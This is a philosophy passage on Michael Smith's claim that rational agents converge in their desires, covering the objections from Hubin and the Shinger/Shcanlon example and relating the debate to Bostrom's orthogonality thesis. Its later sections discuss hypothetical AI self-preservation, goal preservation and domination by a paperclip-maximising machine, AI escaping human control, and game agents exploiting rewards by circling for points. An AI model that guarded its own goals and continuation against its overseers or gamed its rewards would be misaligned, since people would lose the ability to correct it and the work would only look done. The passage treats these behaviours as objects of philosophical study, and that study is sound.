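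Hubin then imagines one person who wants others to flourish, for its own sake, and another who wants others to suffer and die, also for its own sake. He sees no reason to expect them ever to agree, even if both had all the relevant facts and made their desires as systematic as they liked. Perhaps any human being who wants others to suffer also has kinder desires that could eventually change that one, but this would be a lucky fact about human nature, not a result of deliberation.

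Deliberation could even drive people further apart. In another of Hubin's examples, I want income tax to be slightly more progressive than you do. As we both learn more and look for principles behind our views, I become a radical egalitarian and you come to favour laissez-faire. This can happen without either of us making a mistake, because the search for unity can magnify a small difference.

Hubin also doubts that deliberation leads each person to a single result. Just as many theories can fit the same finite set of observations, several general desires might unify a person's particular desires equally well. He calls a set of desires an "admissible successor" to an earlier set if the person could reach it by gaining true beliefs, losing false ones and deliberating correctly. If a set has two admissible successors, two people could begin with identical desires, reason perfectly, and end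 up wanting different things. There would also be no single answer to what such a person would want if she were fully rational, unless some arbitrary feature of her psychology settled it. Smith cannot reply that one successor is closer to what is really desirable, because in his theory nothing is desirable independently of what correct deliberation leads to.

None of this proves that rational agents would diverge, and Hubin says only that he is pessimistic. But the convergence claim is about all possible rational agents, so one coherent exception would refute it. Smith needs some feature of rationality that rules out every exception, and coherence does not seem to be that feature.

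### Shinger and Shcanlon

By 2024 Smith agreed that people can want very different things even if each person's desires are general, coherent and unified. Complete information would not make their desires agree either, because it concerns only the means to what they already want. In *The Moral Problem* he had therefore relied on argument to bring reasoners' beliefs about what is desirable into agreement, with their desires following.

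Moral rationalism seemed to support the claim that ideal reasoners' moral beliefs would agree. Smith thinks that moral facts are supposed to let everyone get along by freely doing what they have reason to do. They couldn't do this if even ideal reasoners were unable to discover them. So if there are any moral facts, ideal reasoners all know them and therefore agree about them. But this argument establishes convergence only on the assumption that there are moral facts, and Smith was hoping to use convergence to show that there are.

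In Smith's account, the reasoners were to reach agreement through Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium. An objection that Smith credits to a 2010 paper by Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath now seems serious to him. It is that a person who starts from bad judgements can make them coherent and still believe something absurd. Ideal reasoners must therefore start from premises that deserve to be believed, and Smith has to say which premises those are.

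He illustrates the difficulty with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names play on those of the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. Both are excellent at their work. Each carefully examines the other's premises and finds what he considers satisfactory grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up with utilitarian beliefs about what is desirable, and his desires match. Shcanlon's beliefs and desires are contractualist, and he accepts moral requirements that a utilitarian does not. Each has brought his whole psychology into equilibrium, and neither regards the other as his equal in judging these matters.

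If both are ideal reasoners, then ideal reasoners do not converge. If at least one of them is not, he must have started from premises that did not deserve belief. It is natural to say that good premises are the ones that lead to knowledge of what is really desirable. But Smith cannot say this, because his argument would then run in a circle:

1. What is desirable is what all ideal reasoners would converge on desiring.
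2. Ideal reasoners are those who reason well from credible premises.
3. Credible premises are those that lead to knowledge of what is desirable.

To apply the third step we must already know what is desirable, but under the first step we find that out by asking what ideal reasoners would want, which is circular. Brink avoids this problem because he thinks that moral facts are independent of what rational people want. He can say that either Shinger or Shcanlon has found the truth and the other has missed it, although he may have trouble telling which. Smith's theory makes moral truth depend on agreement among rational people, so he needs some other way to decide whose agreement counts.

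In 1994 Smith argued that reasoners with bad premises are guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now considers this inadequate, because he never explained how to recognise either fault without assuming which desires ideal reasoners would end up with. Shcanlon may think Shinger arrogant for dismissing premises that Shcanlon finds obvious, but if those premises are false, Shinger was right to dismiss them.

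In one respect, the example of Shinger and Shcanlon damages Smith's argument more than Hubin's lover of suffering does, because it needs no strange initial desires. It shows that *The Moral Problem* gives no account of reasoning that would reveal whether either of them has made a mistake, and Smith says that the book's attempt to show that anything is intrinsically desirable "is a failure". A better account might reveal such a mistake, so the example does not show that convergence is impossible.

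Smith draws a harsher conclusion about the book's arguments taken by themselves. If moral rationalism requires all ideal reasoners to agree, and every attempt to show that they would agree runs into trouble, that is some evidence against moral rationalism. If ordinary moral thought is also committed to moral rationalism, as Smith still believes, the evidence favours an error theory. Smith says he is not surprised that some readers, such as Richard Joyce, took the book to support an error theory.

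Smith has also withdrawn the claim that *all* normative reasons require convergence. He now thinks non-moral reasons can rest on desires that one ideal agent has and another lacks. He no longer minds this arbitrariness, because it leaves each of us free to decide how to live. The change answers Sobel's complaint about ice cream and allows the personal ideals that the 1994 theory would have eliminated.

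Smith keeps the three claims of the original puzzle, along with moral rationalism and the idea that what is desirable depends on what we would desire if our desires were immune to reasoned criticism. He also keeps a smaller convergence claim, that all possible ideal agents share the few desires on which moral reasons depend. He now defends this claim with an argument about what it is to be an agent. Because the argument does not start from anyone's moral opinions, he does not have to choose between Singer's and Scanlon's.

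## What the dispute implies for the claim that intelligence and goals are independent

Smith's convergence claim covers every possible rational agent, including artificial ones. If all fully rational agents want the same things, one might infer that a sufficiently intelligent machine would want what is right. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett describe a similar unspoken assumption, that AI systems will become safer and more moral as they perform better.

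In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued for the opposite view, which he called the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, roughly what Smith calls an intrinsic desire. Bostrom imagines machines whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. By "intelligence" he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it for something more demanding.

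Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version. He prefers to speak of efficiency, the ability to achieve goals in many situations with limited knowledge and resources. He admits that the thesis is false if taken literally, because an agent that wants to be less efficient won't stay efficient for long, and a goal that took five planets' worth of material to describe would cripple any agent that had it. Setting such goals aside, he claims that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with almost any final goal. Someone who denies this must say that, for some goal, a determined society with vast resources and a million years could not build an efficient system that pursued it. This is a claim about what is possible, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns against inferring from it what AI will probably be like.

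Bostrom argues that intelligence and goals could be independent even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, because a very intelligent agent might lack whatever faculty such understanding requires. Armstrong instead leaves moral realism aside, since philosophers disagree about what it means and no experiment can currently settle the matter. He thinks which motivations people could build into an AI is mainly an empirical question.

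Bostrom does cite Smith, but in a footnote and for a different view, the Humean theory of motivation, which Smith defended in 1987. If that theory is true, a machine could learn any number of facts without coming to want anything new, which would support the orthogonality thesis. But Smith also claims that rational people acquire desires to match their moral beliefs, so his full position supports the thesis less than one would think from the footnote. How the convergence claim bears on the thesis has to be inferred from the two definitions.

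### Skill and full rationality

To get from Smith's claim to the denial of Bostrom's, one needs an extra premise:

1. All fully rational agents have the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent is fully rational.
3. So all sufficiently intelligent agents have the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances.

Smith defended the first claim in 1994, and Bostrom and Armstrong must deny the third. They can all be right if the second is false, and it seems to be false on Bostrom's definition of intelligence. Planning and prediction help an agent meet some of Smith's conditions, such as having true beliefs about means. But Smith also requires the agent to justify its desires systematically, and an agent could plan very well without ever attempting this.

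*General purpose intelligence*, an earlier draft of Armstrong's paper, similarly argues that wording affects how plausible a claim sounds. It sounds plausible that all rational beings would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all highly efficient algorithms would carry out the same task. The draft cites an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry.

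The failure of Smith's 1994 argument removes one way of denying the orthogonality thesis, but it does not establish the thesis. If the convergence claim is actually false, the thesis gains some support, because fully rational agents could still want different things.

### Knowing what is right and not caring

If Brink is right, a machine could know every moral truth and be unmoved without being irrational. It would be an amoralist, lacking something like sympathy. Externalism implies only that moral knowledge would not prevent machines from being like this, not that they will be.

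Internalism may seem to offer more protection against an immoral superintelligence, meaning an AI vastly more intelligent than humans. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* discusses Olle Häggström's argument that a superintelligence must be moral if there are objective moral facts, these facts are knowable, and anyone who judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. The first and third assumptions have substantial support among specialists in metaethics. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of them accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent towards internalism.

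Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and does not predict what a machine will do. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, a strict internalist will say that it never really judged killing to be wrong, which Dung remarks "is not comforting". Dung adds that many internalists hold only that a moral judgement motivates people who meet some further condition, such as being practically rational. Smith's practicality requirement has this form, so it allows for an irrational machine that sincerely judges killing to be wrong and kills anyway.

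Brink and Smith would therefore describe the murderous machine differently, but neither has grounds for saying it could not exist. Their disagreement would matter more to someone trying to build a good machine. On Brink's view, the builder would have to give the machine a concern for others as well as moral knowledge, while on Smith's, she could give it moral knowledge and a strong tendency to bring its desires into line with its beliefs about what it would want if fully rational.

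### Pain on future Tuesdays

Rationalists can object that Bostrom's definition of intelligence leaves out part of what makes a mind intelligent. An example that Bostrom takes from Derek Parfit illustrates the objection. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except for those that will fall on a future Tuesday, which he never cares about. So he will choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday, although he knows exactly how the agony will feel and will mind it as much as anyone would when Tuesday comes. He has his facts right and plans well, but Parfit thinks his preference is irrational.

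If Parfit is right, people can be wrong about what to want for its own sake, and it takes thought to notice such mistakes. Seeing that pain matters just as much on a Tuesday is rather like seeing that a law of physics should not have an exception for Tuesdays. A machine far better than we are at finding arbitrary exceptions in its theories ought to be able to find them in its goals too.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use this kind of thought against the argument that AI threatens human survival. The argument's premises are that superintelligent AI may escape human control and that intelligence can go with any goal. They think the first is plausible for *general* intelligence, which is like ours but greater, and the second for *instrumental* intelligence, which finds means to given ends. General intelligence includes the ability to reflect on one's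 goals. A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to wonder whether it was worth doing, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why a superintelligence could not do the same. Peter Railton, whom Dung also discusses, suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other, so that it would be hard to remove the first ability without damaging the second.

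Bostrom answers that Parfit's man may well be irrational but need not be unintelligent, and that an agent with great instrumental skill could be powerful whatever else it lacked. This settles what the thesis means, but not whether a machine could outwit humanity without being able to question its own goals. Dung's better reply is that a machine might be able to question its goals but have no motive to do so. If its only final goal is to make paperclips, giving up that goal would normally lead to fewer paperclips. It might write excellent papers on ethics and still have no motive to do what they recommend.

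Dung's reply assumes that only the goals a machine already has can move it. Smith denies this of rational agents. He thinks a belief about what one would want if fully rational can produce a new intrinsic desire that serves no earlier one. So the reply does not show that the paperclip machine would be *rational*. But the orthogonality thesis requires only that a skilful machine could be unmoved by such beliefs, and nothing about planning or prediction seems to rule that out.

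Müller and Cannon can point out that human beings revise their goals and act on the new ones. Dung suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This seems too narrow, because religious converts and new parents appear to acquire final goals that are not such drives. He also suggests, more promisingly, that the goals of AI systems may come from a process independent of their reasoning, even if ours do not.

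Parfit's example is also very different from a moral case. The man already cares about pain on six days of the week, so the exception conflicts with his own concerns, and Smith's 1994 standard of coherence can explain what is wrong with him. Hubin's two people similarly come to care about strangers because they already care about their friends. An agent that wants paperclips everywhere and every day has no such exception to remove. One can therefore agree with Parfit about Tuesdays and still think that a rational agent could want only paperclips. To criticise that agent, a rationalist needs a requirement about *what* to want, and coherence alone does not supply one.

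### Evidence from AI systems

In reinforcement learning, engineers train a system to maximise a reward they specify. Dung observes that they can train systems to be excellent at maximising almost any reward, including foolish ones. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles indefinitely because this collected points. If the reward fixes the system's goal, then goal and skill vary independently here, which fits Bostrom's thesis. Dung leaves open whether this will hold for systems that can handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks, since such abilities might be learnable only from certain rewards. He also doubts how far the point extends to other training methods.

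Researchers can also ask whether the preferences of language models become more alike as the models become more capable. A positive result could not confirm Smith's convergence claim, which concerns every possible rational agent, because language models are a small and closely related sample. They learn from much of the same human writing, and companies train them to please similar users, so their agreement, like the human agreement that Hubin discussed, might come from what they have in common besides intelligence. A negative result would not refute the claim either, because no existing model is fully rational in Smith's sense.

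### Smith's argument from agency

Smith has replaced his 1994 argument with one based on constitutivism, the view that some norms follow from what it is to be an agent. The new argument bears more directly on the orthogonality thesis because it starts from abilities that look much like what Bostrom calls intelligence.

*Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?* (Davis 2016) sets out an earlier version of Smith's argument. Agents have the capacities to know what the world is like and to realise their desires in it, and these capacities can conflict. A man who wants to believe that he sings well can be sure of satisfying this desire only if he is prepared to ignore the evidence. A stronger desire not to interfere with his own reasoning would remove the conflict, so Smith attributes such a desire to the ideal agent. Smith then extends this desire to cover the agent's future reasoning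 and other people's reasoning, since the agent relies on others as he relies on himself and it would be arbitrary to treat them differently.

The later version depends less on coherence and more on robustness. Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, gives the fuller statement, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Some kinds of thing have a built-in standard. A good parasite is one that succeeds in living off its host, and a good agent is one that succeeds in knowing the world and realising its desires.
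2. An ideal agent does this *robustly*, meaning that it would still do well if things were somewhat different.
3. An agent is vulnerable to its own earlier self, which might have deceived it or neglected the abilities it now needs. If it is safe only because its earlier self happened not to want to do these things, its success is fragile.
4. It is vulnerable to other agents in the same way.
5. Ideal agents must therefore live among other ideal agents, all of whom want everyone to have the capacities of agency and want not to interfere with anyone's use of them.
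6. Since what we have reason to do depends on what our ideal selves would want us to do, everyone has a reason to help others in this way and a reason not to interfere with them.

Smith contrasts his own view with a Humean one, on which an ideal agent may have any intrinsic desires, provided they are coherent. Neither view requires anything beyond the natural world, but Smith thinks his view makes the ideal agent's success more robust, and that even Humeans should count this in its favour. He does not claim to have shown that no other view would do better.

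In *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism*, Bukoski (2016) criticised the earlier version, but his main objections also bear on the later one. Lindeman sets out these objections in *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources* and answers several on Smith's behalf.

Bukoski asks why a good agent has to preserve itself as an agent, when a good missile destroys itself on reaching its target. Lindeman replies that even a missile's guidance system must last until its work is done, and that an agent's work is never done, because things like caring for one's family have no point of completion. This is persuasive about people. But a machine that wants only to make exactly a thousand paperclips does have a point of completion, and it is hard to see why switching itself off then would make it a worse agent.

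Another objection is that other people are not relevantly like one's future self, so an agent might protect its future self and ignore other people. Lindeman answers that an agent may come to depend on anyone, and that even a fully informed agent would not know the future, so only a concern for everyone is completely safe. This answer is hard to reconcile with Smith's 2024 paper, in which ideal agents have total knowledge of means to ends. An agent with that knowledge could presumably tell whom it would be useful to help. Lindeman also concedes that helping someone may enable that person to interfere later.

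Bukoski also suspects that the new argument equivocates on "ideal". Its ideal agent is an excellent specimen of its kind, whereas the ideal self in Smith's theory of reasons is fully rational, and the ideal agent's desires may have no authority over the ideal self. Lindeman answers that an agent without the protective desires might sabotage its own reasoning, so it would be partly luck if it still reached true beliefs about what is desirable. Full rationality is supposed to exclude such luck. This answer works best for the desire to protect one's own reasoning. It extends to a concern for everyone only if the reply about depending on others succeeds.

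Smith mentions Bukoski when he answers the complaint that reasons to help and not to interfere are too vague to guide anyone. He accepts that they are vague but says people can make them more definite by agreeing on social rules, or by reflective equilibrium that starts from these reasons rather than from the moral opinions people happen to hold. This is a reasonable answer about vagueness, but it does not answer the objections about the missile and about other people.

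### An agent that wants only paperclips

Suppose a machine is a superb planner, knows every relevant fact, and wants only that there be as many paperclips as possible. It does not clearly fail any of Smith's 1994 tests. More information will not change its goal, since the information concerns only means. Vividly imagining a world without people will not change it either, if only paperclips please the machine. Its desires are perfectly unified because it has just one. One could ask why it wants paperclips and not staples, as Smith might ask someone who wants only coffee ice cream, but a more general desire for office supplies would not make it moral.

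The machine might also believe, correctly, that it would still want only paperclips after ideal deliberation. Its desire then matches its belief about what it would want if fully rational, so it has no incoherence of that kind to resolve. Either it has made some mistake that the 1994 theory does not identify, or it is fully rational and the convergence claim is false. If it is fully rational, the 1994 theory implies that nobody has any normative reasons, so the machine has no reason to spare us.

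By the 2024 test, the machine falls short as an agent and is open to criticism because it lacks two moral desires: the desire that everyone have the capacities of agency and the desire to refrain from interfering. Its desire for paperclips does not count against it, since Smith now allows non-moral desires to be arbitrary. An ideal agent could devote its spare time to paperclips as long as it also had the two moral desires and gave them enough weight.

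The paperclip machine would protect some agents as a means to its goal. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals will tend to preserve themselves and keep their goals from changing, because this helps them achieve those goals. The machine would look after its own abilities for this reason, and it would help other agents only while they were useful. Smith's ideal agent, by contrast, wants others to have these capacities as an end in itself.

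If the machine is powerful enough to dominate everyone else, it seems not to need other agents' goodwill, and therefore not to need the moral desires. Smith considers domination as one way a Humean might try to make an ideal agent secure. He replies that in nearby possible worlds the agent is not more powerful than the others, and they interfere with it. *The Ethics of Agency* adds that an ideal agent's capacity to realise its desires must not depend on its having particular abilities.

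This reply gets weaker as the machine gets more powerful. A small change in circumstances could leave a machine with a slight advantage vulnerable, but one with an enormous advantage would lose only in remote possible worlds. It may then be more secure than an agent who relies on its neighbours' good character. Smith's ideal agents also depend on their circumstances, because they need the agents around them to be ideal too.

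The machine is also protected by *other* agents' desires not to interfere, while its own desire not to interfere does little to protect it. It would be safest if everyone else had that desire and it did not. Smith excludes this arrangement by requiring all ideal agents to meet the same standard. That may be a good account of what makes agents good of their kind, but it does not show that the machine would make more paperclips by caring about anyone.

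For the same reason, Smith's new argument does not contradict the orthogonality thesis, even though the argument is about knowledge and the satisfaction of desires. Smith judges an agent partly by how secure its success is among other agents, while Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill. A brilliant engineer in a war zone may be less likely to finish her bridge than a mediocre one in a peaceful town, but she is not a worse engineer. Similarly, the machine could fall far short of Smith's ideal and still plan better than any human being.

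On Smith's view, the machine may even have no normative reasons. It might be very good at making paperclips but, like the cat that meows at the door, lack the concepts that having such reasons requires. If it had the concepts, accepted Smith's argument and could exercise what he calls self-control, it would bring itself to do what it believed it had most reason to do. But it could be an excellent planner and still reject the argument, or accept it and lack the self-control.
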